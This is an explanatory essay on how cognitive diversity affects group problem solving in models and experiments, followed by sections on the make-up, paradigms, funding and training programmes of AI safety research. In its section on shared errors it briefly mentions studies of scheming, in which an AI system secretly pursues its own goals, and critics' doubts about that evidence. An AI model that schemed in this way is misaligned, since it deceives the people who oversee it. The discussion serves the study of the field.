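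The six-place ring meets all the conditions, so it can show why the theorem is true. If we choose ten agents by tossing a coin, with heads for the one-step agent and tails for the two-step agent, the chance of getting at least one of each is 1 − 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.8%, and any group with both reaches 100. If we instead toss the coin 1,000 times and keep the ten best agents, they will almost certainly be ten copies of the one-step agent, which average 66.7.

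Thompson objects that this is hardly surprising, because the random group almost certainly contains every agent in the pool, including the best one, while the other group contains many copies of the best one. Page had suggested that an employer choosing 200 people from thousands of applicants should keep the theorem in mind and not simply rank them by a crude ability score. Thompson replies that the theorem can't support this advice unless the employer can clone the applicants. Ten people painting a house would divide up the work instead of all painting the same wall, as ten copies of a program would.

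Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, defends the theorem and argues that Thompson doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. A simple theorem can be useful if it makes people notice something they had overlooked, and employers may well overlook that their top candidates all think alike. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that any particular group of candidates thinks alike. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the assumptions also make the random group always agree unanimously on the correct answer, which few real committees do. He also proves a theorem of similar form, without clones, in which ability beats diversity. The conclusions of both theorems come mostly from their assumptions.

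### Is it diversity or randomness?

The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem and usually violates its assumptions. If the second-highest place is too far from the highest, every agent will get stuck at the second-highest. Thompson reproduced the simulation's result, but she argues that the random groups may have won because they were random, since computer scientists have long known that adding randomness can improve a search. To test this, she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, and they did worse than the typical random group.

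Grim and colleagues got the opposite result from Thompson. Their most diverse groups beat random groups at every setting they compared, probably because the two studies measured diversity differently. Thompson used Hong and Page's own score, which compares two agents' lists position by position. By this score, agents with the steps (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) are completely different, although both use the same three steps. Ten agents could get the maximum score with only 10 of the 20 step sizes that Hong and Page allowed. Ten random agents would together have about 16 on average, since 20 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰) ≈ 16. Grim and colleagues instead built their groups to repeat as few step sizes as possible.

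Thompson's own examples support this explanation. She lists the ten best agents from one run, which have 10 different step sizes between them, and a sample group of ten random agents, which have 19. Singer, one of Grim's co-authors, defends the diversity interpretation at greater length in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) and concludes that researchers need to be clearer about how they measure diversity.

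If coverage is what matters, then a group benefits from a new member who can try something nobody else in the group can.

### When experts do better

An expert, in the ordinary sense, is someone who does well on many problems of the same kind. Grim and colleagues tested whether the top agents in Hong and Page's simulation were experts by comparing each agent's scores on two different random rings. The correlation was only 0.16. An agent that did well on one ring had mostly been lucky, so the simulation doesn't show random groups beating experts.

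They then made the rings smoother, so that nearby solutions tended to have similar values, as they often do in real problems. They assigned random values to only some of the places and let the values rise or fall roughly steadily in between. The smoothing factor is the average distance between the places with random values. With a factor of 1, the correlation rose to 0.89, and with a factor of 2 it was 0.96, so the top agents now had a skill that carried over to new problems.

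On these smoother rings, groups of top agents started to beat groups of random agents at a smoothing factor of about 4, if no step was longer than 12. The margin was small, though, with the top agents averaging 0.760 and the random agents 0.756 at a factor of 6.

Random groups again did better than expert groups when agents could take longer steps. At a smoothing factor of 8, this happened once the longest possible step reached 24 places. Grim and colleagues suggest a rough rule that random groups do better when the longest step is at least three times the smoothing factor. In other words, experts do best when people have only a few ways to approach a problem, and varied groups do best when there are many approaches and the experts all use the same ones.

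How the group works together also matters. Hong and Page's agents take turns, but a group could instead search all at once and then continue from the best solution anyone has found. In groups of nine that worked this way, mixes of experts and random agents beat both all-expert and all-random groups, and those with three or four experts did better than those with five or more. Smaller groups did relatively better with experts.

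Research on real groups gives some reason to doubt that most scientific problems favour variety. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, earlier studies found that diversity matters more than ability when a group has to estimate a quantity, while ability tends to matter more for difficult technical or mathematical problems. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, argue that Hong and Page's model is inadequate for studying the trade-off between diversity and ability. The model does establish that a mixed group can beat a group of copies of its best member, but it doesn't show how often research problems resemble the ring of random values it uses.

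### How sharing results can mislead a whole field

Hong and Page's agents can see exactly how good each solution is. Scientists usually have to estimate this from noisy results, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a different model to study what happens when scientists share those results. Each scientist in the model repeatedly uses whichever of two treatments they think has the higher success rate, sees how many patients recover, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. Nobody tests a treatment they think is worse, so if everybody gives up on the better treatment, they get no new evidence about it and never return to it.

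Suppose four doctors know that an old treatment works for 50% of patients, but don't know that a new one works for 60%. Ada and Cleo start out as if they had seen the new treatment succeed in 3 of 5 patients, so they use it. Ben and Dan start out as if they had seen it succeed in 2 of 5, so they use the old one. Ada and Cleo each treat ten patients, and by bad luck the new treatment succeeds only 3 times for Ada and 5 times for Cleo.

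If all four doctors share their results, everyone adds 8 successes in 20 patients to what they believed before. If they instead form a ring, in the order Ada, Ben, Cleo and Dan, each hears only from two neighbours, so Ada and Cleo don't hear about each other's patients.

| Doctor | Estimate before the round | After, if everyone shares | After, if only neighbours share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 3/5 = 0.60 | 11/25 = 0.44 | 6/15 = 0.40 |
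| Ben | 2/5 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 |
| Cleo | 3/5 = 0.60 | 11/25 = 0.44 | 8/15 = 0.53 |
| Dan | 2/5 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 | 10/25 = 0.40 |

When everyone shares, all four estimates are below 0.50 and the doctors abandon the better treatment for good. In the ring, Cleo keeps using it. If 6 of her 10 patients recover in every later round, Ben and Dan will change their minds after three more rounds, and Ada will follow a round later, after hearing from them.

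The doctors who share everything are more likely to make this mistake. They give up after the first round if the new treatment succeeds in 9 or fewer of the 20 patients, which has a probability of about 13%. The doctors in the ring all give up only if Ada and Cleo each have 4 or fewer successes in 10, which has a probability of about 3%.

But Cleo's persistence helps only if the new treatment is better. If it worked for 40% of patients, 8 successes in 20 is what we would expect. The doctors who shared everything would be right to stop, and Cleo would be giving ten more people a worse treatment.

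Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer looked for bacteria in biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found none. Most researchers lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. Zollman suggests that the field might have discovered the cause sooner if fewer people had heard of Palmer's result.

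*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) found that limited communication helps only if the problem is hard, for example because the treatments are almost equally good, each scientist has little data or there are few scientists. If each doctor treated 1,000 patients per round instead of ten, a treatment that works 60% of the time would almost never look worse than one that works 50% of the time, so sharing everything would do no harm.

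### Transient diversity

In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), Zollman found two ways to keep a community from settling on one option too early. Scientists can hear about fewer of each other's results, or they can start with beliefs so strong that a few bad results don't change their minds. Either works alone, but if both are used, the scientists may never agree, even after the evidence has been gathered. Zollman concludes that a community needs transient diversity, in which members pursue different options long enough to test them and then converge.

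*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* (Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, 2023) reports the same pattern in several other kinds of model. Groups reach better solutions if members start from different places, search in different ways, talk less often, copy each other imperfectly or are slow to give up their own ideas. These also make the group slower to agree. If a decision is urgent or the problem is simple, the delay can outweigh the benefit of a better solution.

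This makes stubbornness look better than Kuhn's remark about newcomers does. If people who are attached to a theory keep testing it after others have left, they protect the field from deciding too early. The psychologists who kept working on neural networks did roughly what Cleo does. But the models also contain stubborn agents who are wrong, and nobody can tell at the time which ones are right.

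Experiments with people give mixed support for limiting contact within a group. In one game, players combine ingredients into medicines, and successful medicines become ingredients for better ones. More than half of the groups with limited contact avoided getting trapped by their early choices, while all of the groups in which everyone could see everyone else's work got trapped. But a large study using a different task found that fully connected groups did best even on complex problems. The participants kept trying different things although they could all see the same results. A follow-up found that players noticed what their neighbours were doing and avoided repeating it. Unlike the simulated agents, people can preserve variety on purpose, so cutting them off from each other may be unnecessary.

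A community's variety also doesn't necessarily benefit everyone in it. Smaldino and colleagues describe a model in which a dominant group ignores the results of a marginalised group, while the marginalised group learns from both. The marginalised group became more likely to reach the correct belief than it would have been without this bias, and the dominant group became less likely. So scholars who discount their under-represented colleagues' work may be reducing their own chances of being right.

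Where the variety is within a community also matters. In simulations, Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that communities do best when people with different abilities work side by side, but do better in the long run when people work near others with the same knowledge, because the community then stays varied for longer. For example, a biologist in a team of physicists may soon share their knowledge and work on the same problems.

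### Followers and mavericks

*Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon, 2009) models how scientists choose what to work on. Each square on a grid represents an approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn from it. Most of the grid is flat, with two hills. Some scientists are followers, who look at the neighbouring squares their colleagues have tried and move to a better one if they see it. Others are mavericks, who prefer squares nobody has tried.

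In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, communities made up only of followers did worse than scientists who ignored each other, and communities of mavericks did far better than either. When mavericks joined a community of followers, the followers also discovered more, because the mavericks led them to the hills. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that a mixture of followers and mavericks is ideal in many areas of research.

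Jason Alexander, Johannes Himmelreich and Christopher Thompson dispute this conclusion in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2015). They trace it to errors in the original study, which they argue gives no epistemic reason to mix the two types. Replacing a few followers with mavericks helps, but so does replacing the rest, so a mixture is best only if mavericks have some other disadvantage, such as needing more money. They also found that deliberately looking for untried approaches isn't always the best strategy, and that on more complicated landscapes there is reason to doubt the value of learning from others at all.

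Johanna Thoma (2015) rebuilt the model with what she considers more plausible rules, which let scientists see and move beyond the adjoining squares. In her version, a mixture of explorers and followers did better, provided the scientists weren't too inflexible or too ignorant of each other's work. So the case for mixing depends on details of the rules that nobody has measured in real scientists.

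Members of the all-maverick community all follow the same rule, and they spread out because the rule is to avoid each other's work. A research organisation could similarly get people to try different approaches by agreeing on who will do what, without recruiting different kinds of people. That wouldn't help if none of them had the method they needed, as with the copies of the one-step agent on the small ring.

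### When everyone takes the same advice

Communities may also become less varied because researchers use the same AI tools. *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates communities of 100 research teams, each making 20 yes-or-no decisions about its methods. A team developing a drug, for example, has to choose how to screen molecules by computer and how to run trials with patients. The value of each decision depends on several of the others. An AI tool can advise on the ten computational decisions.

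In each round, a team sometimes copies its most successful neighbour. Otherwise it either changes one of the decisions it has the expertise to make or asks the AI tool. It adopts a change only if its results improve. The simplest version of the tool recommends the computational decisions of the community's most successful team to everyone, regardless of the rest of their research, which in Zollman's terms puts every team in contact with the same colleague.

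Fazelpour and colleagues varied how often teams used the tool, how much the teams could do by themselves, and how much the computational decisions depended on the other decisions. They ran each combination 1,000 times and compared the results with those of communities that had no AI.

The simple tool reduced the variety of methods by about 25% on average, but communities that used it a little or moderately ended up with better methods when the computational decisions could be made almost independently of the rest. When each decision's value depended on ten decisions, including itself, the tool helped if about eight or more of these were in the same half of the problem. If seven or fewer were, it made little difference at best, and heavy use did harm.

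Nearly all communities improved faster at first with the tool. Teams that could change only 5 of their 20 decisions without help kept a small advantage at the end. For the most capable teams, which could change 15, the early gains often turned into losses, because these teams would have found better methods if they had explored for longer.

Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. In one, the tool picked at random among the most successful 10% of teams instead of always recommending the best one. This helped only where the computational decisions were largely independent, since choosing advice at random doesn't make it suit a team any better. In the other, the tool recommended the single computational change that would most improve the team's own results. This helped in a much wider range of conditions and, when teams used the tool lightly, kept as much variety as there was without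 AI, or slightly more. It worked better still if teams spent more of their own effort on the decisions the tool couldn't advise on.

The personalised tool is very idealised, however, because it has complete information about a team's methods and exactly how much each change would help. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that made some errors and found a similar pattern, but real tools could go wrong in more systematic ways, for example by reinforcing what a team already believes. The simulation may also understate the harm from bad advice, because teams see at once when it doesn't work and lose only a round, while a real laboratory might not find out for years. The results are good evidence that uniform advice can be harmful even when everyone judges it correctly, but they don't estimate how AI is affecting any actual field.

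### From a person's background to how they search

In all these models, people agree on what a better solution is, or at least on what would count as evidence for one. On the small ring, the agents all accept that 100 is better than 60. During a paradigm change, scientists don't agree on how to score solutions, so one group may give 100 to a solution that another group gives 30. The models therefore apply best to normal science, including the search for solutions once a new paradigm is in place. They are much less useful for explaining how a field changes its standards.

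The models also start with agents who already differ in their search rules, knowledge or beliefs, but who have no gender, nationality or degree. When Hong and Page's paper came out, the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks* explained that diversity in the study meant differences in how people encode problems and try to solve them, and not necessarily in race, gender, age or life experience. People have nevertheless cited the result to support university diversity requirements and in a brief to the US Supreme Court. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that treating different kinds of diversity as the same leads to unjustified inferences.

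How much a mix of backgrounds helps depends on how strongly background predicts the way people search. Suppose a problem needs both the one-step and the two-step rule. In one group of people, 60% use the one-step rule and 40% use the two-step rule, and in another group the percentages are reversed. Two people from the same group will have both rules 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), compared with 52% for one person from each group (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Mixing the groups hardly helps, and it would be much better to ask people which rule they use.

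If the split were 95% to 5% instead, a pair from the same group would have both rules only 9.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for a mixed pair. Choosing people by background would then work nearly as well as asking them how they search, and it would be especially useful if they couldn't describe it.

The link is sometimes this strong for disciplinary background. Only a minority of physicists of Crick's generation could have worked out how a helix scatters X-rays, but hardly any biologists could have. Page's argument in *Making the Difference* is about people with "diverse tools", which fits differences in training well. For demographic background, the evidence covered so far shows modest differences in the topics people choose and mixed results on novelty. Neither finding shows whether people search differently once they are working on the same problem. To find out, researchers would have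 to give the same unsolved problem to people who differ in gender or nationality but have similar training, and record how each person represents it and what they try. Even a strong link wouldn't mean that these backgrounds are necessary for variety, since in the models it can also come from limited communication, stubbornness or a rule against repeating colleagues' work.

The differences would also have to last. In a model of organisational learning that Smaldino and colleagues describe, members gradually adopt the organisation's beliefs while the organisation learns from its members. The organisation ends up with more accurate beliefs when its members adopt the official view more slowly. An employer who recruits people because they think differently and then trains them to work like everyone else may lose the difference before benefiting from it.

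## Who does AI safety research, and does the field have a paradigm?

AI safety research aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. It includes alignment, the narrower technical problem of keeping the goals and behaviour of highly capable AI systems compatible with human values. But according to Chin's overview of the field for newcomers, many researchers say "AI safety" when they mean alignment, while engineers use it for the safety of self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft.

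In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss the simplest definition of AI safety, under which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI. They find this definition appealing but argue that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The definition also determines who counts as an AI safety researcher. Someone who tests whether a medical image classifier works on blurry scans counts under this broad definition, but does not work on alignment.

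### Do researchers agree on the problem?

Chin calls AI safety pre-paradigmatic. Researchers in any science disagree about solutions, but AI safety researchers also disagree about what problem they are trying to solve. Each organisation tends to base its research agenda on its own version of the problem.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began before neural networks became powerful. Its researchers worried about an AI that repeatedly improves its own source code, and they studied the theory of rational agents. A second group follows Paul Christiano, who argued that systems much like current neural networks might become dangerous without any new understanding of intelligence. This group works on how people can supervise such systems. A third group expects AI to become more like a brain and draws on neuroscience. The first group would count a theorem about how an agent should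 reason about itself as progress, while the second might consider it irrelevant.

Chin calls these approaches paradigms, but in Kuhn's terms they are closer to competing schools, because none of them is accepted by the whole field. Chin also thinks the variety may be useful, since different researchers will make progress on different ways AI could fail.

The essay *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* takes a less favorable view of this situation in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations a neural network performs internally. Following Kuhn, it argues that research without a paradigm amounts to collecting facts mostly at random. It compares interpretability researchers to people who have found a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, and also when two separate gases mix. Without the concept of entropy, these people would conclude that the quantity stands for several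 unrelated things. Interpretability researchers often draw the same conclusion about parts of a network.

### Has the work converged anyway?

Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, uses Kuhn to reach the opposite conclusion about the same subfield. He argues that it has a paradigm, that it has been through two "waves", or miniature paradigms, and that the second recently entered a crisis. In a reply, Adam Shai regretted that the subfield had inherited its paradigm from computational neuroscience, because many years of work on brains have shown how hard that kind of science is.

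There is also a broader case that AI safety has converged, because many researchers now run experiments on existing language models, whatever they think the ultimate problem is. In early 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed roughly 125 alignment researchers on which directions they found promising (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, 2024). The respondents were most enthusiastic about interpretability and evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), and least enthusiastic about theory.

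But most of the same researchers thought current work was not on track to solve alignment and did not cover the plausible approaches well. That would be odd in normal science, where people trust the field's methods. These researchers may be in a crisis, or they may never have had a paradigm and may be using the tools that give results. Berg and colleagues suspect that researchers favor evaluations and interpretability because these offer quick, measurable progress. However, their company, AE Studio, pursues neglected approaches to alignment and so has an interest in finding that the popular ones fall short.

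There is also some evidence that the field's standards for judging work are unsettled. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such a check is 0% to about 28%. Navaie coded the papers alone, as a pilot for a larger study. His measure will also miss many checks, because a paper usually can't cite a replication done after it comes out.

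AI safety as a whole looks pre-paradigmatic because researchers disagree about the problem and what would count as solving it. Researchers in some areas, such as interpretability, share enough methods and examples that those areas arguably have small paradigms of their own.

### What would a paradigm change be?

If AI safety research has no paradigm, the change to hope for would be a first one, with most researchers coming to agree on a problem and on how to judge progress. Kuhn's remark about newcomers wouldn't apply directly, because a pre-paradigmatic field has no established rules for them to be free of. The founding of experimental psychology is a better comparison than the fall of Ptolemy's astronomy. According to Ben-David and Collins, what mattered in psychology was that people had posts to move to and students to train.

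If AI safety research has converged on experiments with current language models, a paradigm change would mean replacing that research programme with a different one. Kuhn's remark then applies in full, and people who trained in the field might find it hard to imagine doing anything else. On Sharkey's view, the change might be much smaller and affect only interpretability.

AI safety has already had one large change of direction. According to Chin, much of the early work came from MIRI and concerned the nature of agents, and the focus moved to neural networks as deep learning succeeded. The object of study changed, which doesn't usually happen in physics. The researchers changed too, because much of the newer work began in alignment teams at companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind. It is therefore hard to say whether new researchers caused the change in focus or arrived because of it.

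### Who are the researchers?

Berg and colleagues recruited almost all their respondents by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. They offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. Nobody knows how many researchers saw the post, so the survey has no meaningful response rate, and it will have missed people who don't read the forum.

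Most respondents were under 30. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four called themselves conservative. Berg and colleagues report that 84% of respondents were men, and say elsewhere that men outnumbered women by about nine to one. These figures can both be true if about 9% were women and the remaining 7% were neither men nor women or did not answer.

Men and women in the survey also differed noticeably on basic questions, including whether alignment research requires an engineering background. This would matter for recruitment if it held up, but only about 11 of the 125 respondents (9%) were women, so a few different respondents could have changed the result.

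MATS, a training programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, has published figures that do not depend on who answers a survey. The percentages here count only men and women.

| Group | Men for each woman | Men as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Mentors, winter 2023–24 | 12 | 92% |
| Participants, winter 2023–24 | 4 | 80% |
| Applicants, winter 2023–24 | 4.6 | 82% |
| Applicants, summer 2024 | 2.6 | 72% |

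Men made up a larger share of the established researchers than of the people trying to join them. That could mean the field is changing, or women leave it sooner. The fall from 82% to 72% happened between two consecutive rounds of applications, so it might also reflect where MATS advertised. These figures are two years old and cover one programme.

Data on discipline, nationality and ethnicity are harder to find. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the field as highly concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, but it doesn't count researchers by country, and where people work doesn't establish their nationality. *What is the alignment community thinking?* began with a panel of 14 researchers, most of whom focus on the risk that AI causes suffering on a vast scale, so that panel was narrower than the title suggests. None of these numbers is a precise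 baseline for measuring whether recruitment has become more varied.

### A community with shared ideas

Many people in AI safety came to it through the same few intellectual movements. The best-known account is by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They studied how a community that draws on three overlapping sets of ideas sustains itself:

- effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources
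- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future
- the study of existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term prospects.

They looked at four places where members of this community meet or produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. To illustrate this, they describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. She keeps reading research on the same forums in her spare time, and the people who persuaded her that the problem matters also taught her what good work on it looks like.

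Funding often comes from the same community as the researchers. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with close ties to effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder. According to Transformer, researchers, funders and company staff in the Bay Area are often friends, housemates or partners.

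This is good evidence that a close-knit community exists, but not good evidence of how much AI safety research it produces. Ahmed and colleagues chose to describe this community and leave out the others.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and found a very different field. The most common subject was how AI systems cope with noisy data and outliers. The least common of their eight categories was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether an AI will allow people to correct it. They conclude that AI safety continues older work on making technology safe, and that the field should welcome people who don't share the concern about existential risk.

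Their method partly explains the contrast. They searched for papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". The term "robust" will bring in many papers on noisy data, although they screened out papers that gave no safety motive. They stopped searching in November 2023 and left out the forums where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe does much of its thinking. The two studies therefore cover little of the same work. If both kinds of work count as AI safety, the field already has more variety than its critics say, but much of that variety is among people who may rarely read each other's work.

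### The division between safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics also try to prevent harm from AI, but they concentrate on harms happening now, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. If a safety researcher traced a failure to a badly specified goal, an ethics researcher would ask whose goal it was and whom the failure harmed. Some ethics researchers argue that attention to speculative catastrophes diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that they can't work out from a call for justice what to change in a model.

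Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers work together. They collected 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, scored each paper by its safety and ethics keywords, and used the papers to assign their authors to a group. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorships were between people in the same group.

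That figure probably exaggerates the separation, because the labels come from the same papers as the co-authorships. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts toward both of their labels and makes them more likely to get the same one, so some of the 83.1% is automatic. Roytburg and Miller compared their results with those from randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling removes this automatic agreement and so can't correct for it. They also found that 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used both kinds of keyword.

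They warn that the connection between safety and ethics depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors appear on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains between the two groups, but the figure was still 86.4% after the labels were shuffled. In most networks where a few people write a great many papers, chains between any two groups will run through those people.

Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other in five steps, compared with 21.5% after shuffling, which is a better sign of separation. The two groups do seem to be separated, but less than the headline figure suggests. The data also cover only people who publish at conferences, so they leave out much of the work on LessWrong.

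### Distance from academic publishing

Safety researchers have practical reasons for avoiding journals and conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a wait he compared to three years in other fields. When David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy.

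AI safety researchers get criticism on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, often faster and in more detail than a conference reviewer would give. But working on alignment professionally is not enough to become a member of the Alignment Forum, and new members need the trust of existing ones. This is a problem because, as Longino argued, criticism is unlikely to expose an assumption that all the critics share.

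The separation has already caused some problems. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream venues and reinvent existing methods. Company researchers face a separate problem, which a more varied research team wouldn't fix. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that most of the comments that people outside the research team made on draft papers were about how the work would look, and that this affected which projects researchers took on.

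### The case for getting on with existing work

AI safety organisations mostly say they want people who can carry out existing research well. Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* reports on 31 interviews from early 2024, when MATS sorted researchers into three types. Connectors create new research agendas, Iterators run experiments on existing ones, and Amplifiers manage and communicate.

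MATS updated that study with 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Employers still strongly preferred Iterators. They also said they had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who needed little help and whom a trusted colleague could vouch for. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, so organisations can choose from many candidates who already know the field.

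Someone from another discipline usually needs more time. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. A newcomer who needs two years to become useful loses half of the available time if dangerous AI is four years away, but only a fifth if it is ten years away. The simulations of group problem solving also suggest that variety is worth less when a decision is urgent.

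This is a serious argument, but hiring managers are a poor source for part of it. MATS told a reader that most organisations are founded by one person with a new agenda, and that everyone else there works on that agenda. Such organisations will nearly always report that they need Iterators, whether or not the field has the right agendas. Interviews with hiring managers also miss people whose agendas nobody has funded yet, because those people are not hiring.

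Fast progress in AI may also reduce the need for Iterators. Most of the technical organisations that MATS interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. MATS thinks that training people to set agendas may do more good than training more people to follow them. These are impressions from a small number of interviews by an organisation that trains researchers, and MATS has not formally checked how well its 2024 findings held up. Still, if AI advances very quickly, it would probably automate some of the work that employers are hiring for now.

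### Shared assumptions and shared errors

The main reply to the argument from short time is that having little time makes it more important that researchers don't all make the same mistake. Suppose three teams check whether an AI system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). If a shared assumption causes their misses, all three will miss it 20% of the time, and adding a fourth team with the same assumption won't help.

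Transformer describes a possible case. A group of researchers has criticised studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They point out that a small, overlapping set of authors wrote most of these papers and belongs to a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. People who are worried about AI may be too ready to interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. The critics compare this to research fifty years ago in which scientists who hoped that apes could learn language read too much into what the apes did. They take scheming seriously and want better evidence for it.

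Researchers who think scheming is far-fetched might make the opposite error and dismiss the same behaviour when it is real. A field is safer with both kinds of researchers looking at the evidence, provided they take each other's objections seriously.

The survey by Berg and colleagues suggests that alignment researchers disagree more than they realise. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) within five years, but thought that most of their colleagues did. More than 55% wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary, and they expected their colleagues to be less keen. The answers date from early 2024, and opinions about timing may have changed a great deal since. If researchers keep quiet about doubts because they think everyone else is convinced, an organisation could get some of the benefit of a more varied staff by asking its current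 staff to write down their views before they hear anyone else's.

How much this would help depends on which assumptions people share. Chin finds that almost everyone in the field accepts that AI could become far more powerful, that this could go badly, and that people can do something about it now. Asking existing staff may reveal disagreements about methods or timing, but not a mistake in a belief that led all of them to join.

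## What happened when AI safety programmes looked for different kinds of researcher?

In 2022 Conjecture, an AI company in London, ran an incubator called Refine to produce alignment researchers who thought differently from existing ones. It accepted five people, and its organisers judged it a failure by its main measure. A fellowship that started the same summer recruited academics from other disciplines and is still running. MATS, the largest training programme in the field, mostly teaches people to work on existing research agendas, but some of its alumni have started unusual ones.

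### Refine

Most training programmes pair a newcomer with an established researcher. Refine's organiser thought that newcomers trained this way learn to see the problem as their mentor does, and then struggle to imagine a very different approach. He wanted conceptual researchers, who work on what the alignment problem is and how to solve it, and he wanted each to have a radically different agenda.

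From August to October 2022, the participants spent two weeks studying the history and philosophy of science and the alignment problem, and ten weeks proposing, discussing and writing up ideas. Their only regular mentor was the organiser, who acted as a generalist and would discuss any approach, including what it assumed and where it failed. If nobody could see how to improve an idea, the participant wrote it up and started on another.

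Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022), published a few weeks after the programme ended, gives the score as 0 out of 5. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working on alignment directly.

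Refine seems to have gone well as training. Its five participants published about 25 posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and several alignment researchers told the organiser that the participants understood the problem deeply by the end. All five said they would highly recommend the programme.

The organiser gives three explanations for the score. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists (the community around LessWrong), so linguists and sociologists were unlikely to apply. He had also not selected strictly enough for people who wanted to start conceptual work at once, could cope with working alone, had their own ideas and could change their minds. Most participants did well on these traits, but each was weak on at least one. Finally, he thinks the programme should have begun with an overview of existing research and a determined attempt to find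 flaws in it.

The last explanation can be reconciled with Refine's premise that learning the field from insiders narrows people's thinking. That premise might suggest that studying more of the field's existing research would make things worse, but people can study many approaches without becoming an apprentice in any of them. The successful outsiders on InnoCentive did something similar when they concentrated on the field a problem came from.

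The organiser also came to doubt the goal of training people to find new research directions. He argues that it leaves the hardest question, what needs to be done to solve alignment, to somebody else. He thinks it could make sense if there were plenty of time, or for someone with no ideas of their own. He had a plan he believed in, so he went back to it, and Conjecture planned no more cohorts. This explains why he stopped, but it gives little reason to think the field has enough research agendas.

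### What can five people show?

Four of Refine's five participants came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. But they had come through the same few online communities, and four of them had already thought a great deal about alignment, so their assumptions probably varied much less than their nationalities. Refine therefore did not test how a sociologist would approach the alignment problem.

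Five people are also too few to show that the format doesn't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically different agenda, all five would fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). With a 10% chance each, all five would fail about 59% of the time, even though a programme with that success rate could be very valuable.

The programme had no comparison group, so nobody knows what the same people would have done under established mentors, or with only a stipend. It also had only one mentor, so the effect of having a generalist mentor can't be separated from the effect of having this particular person.

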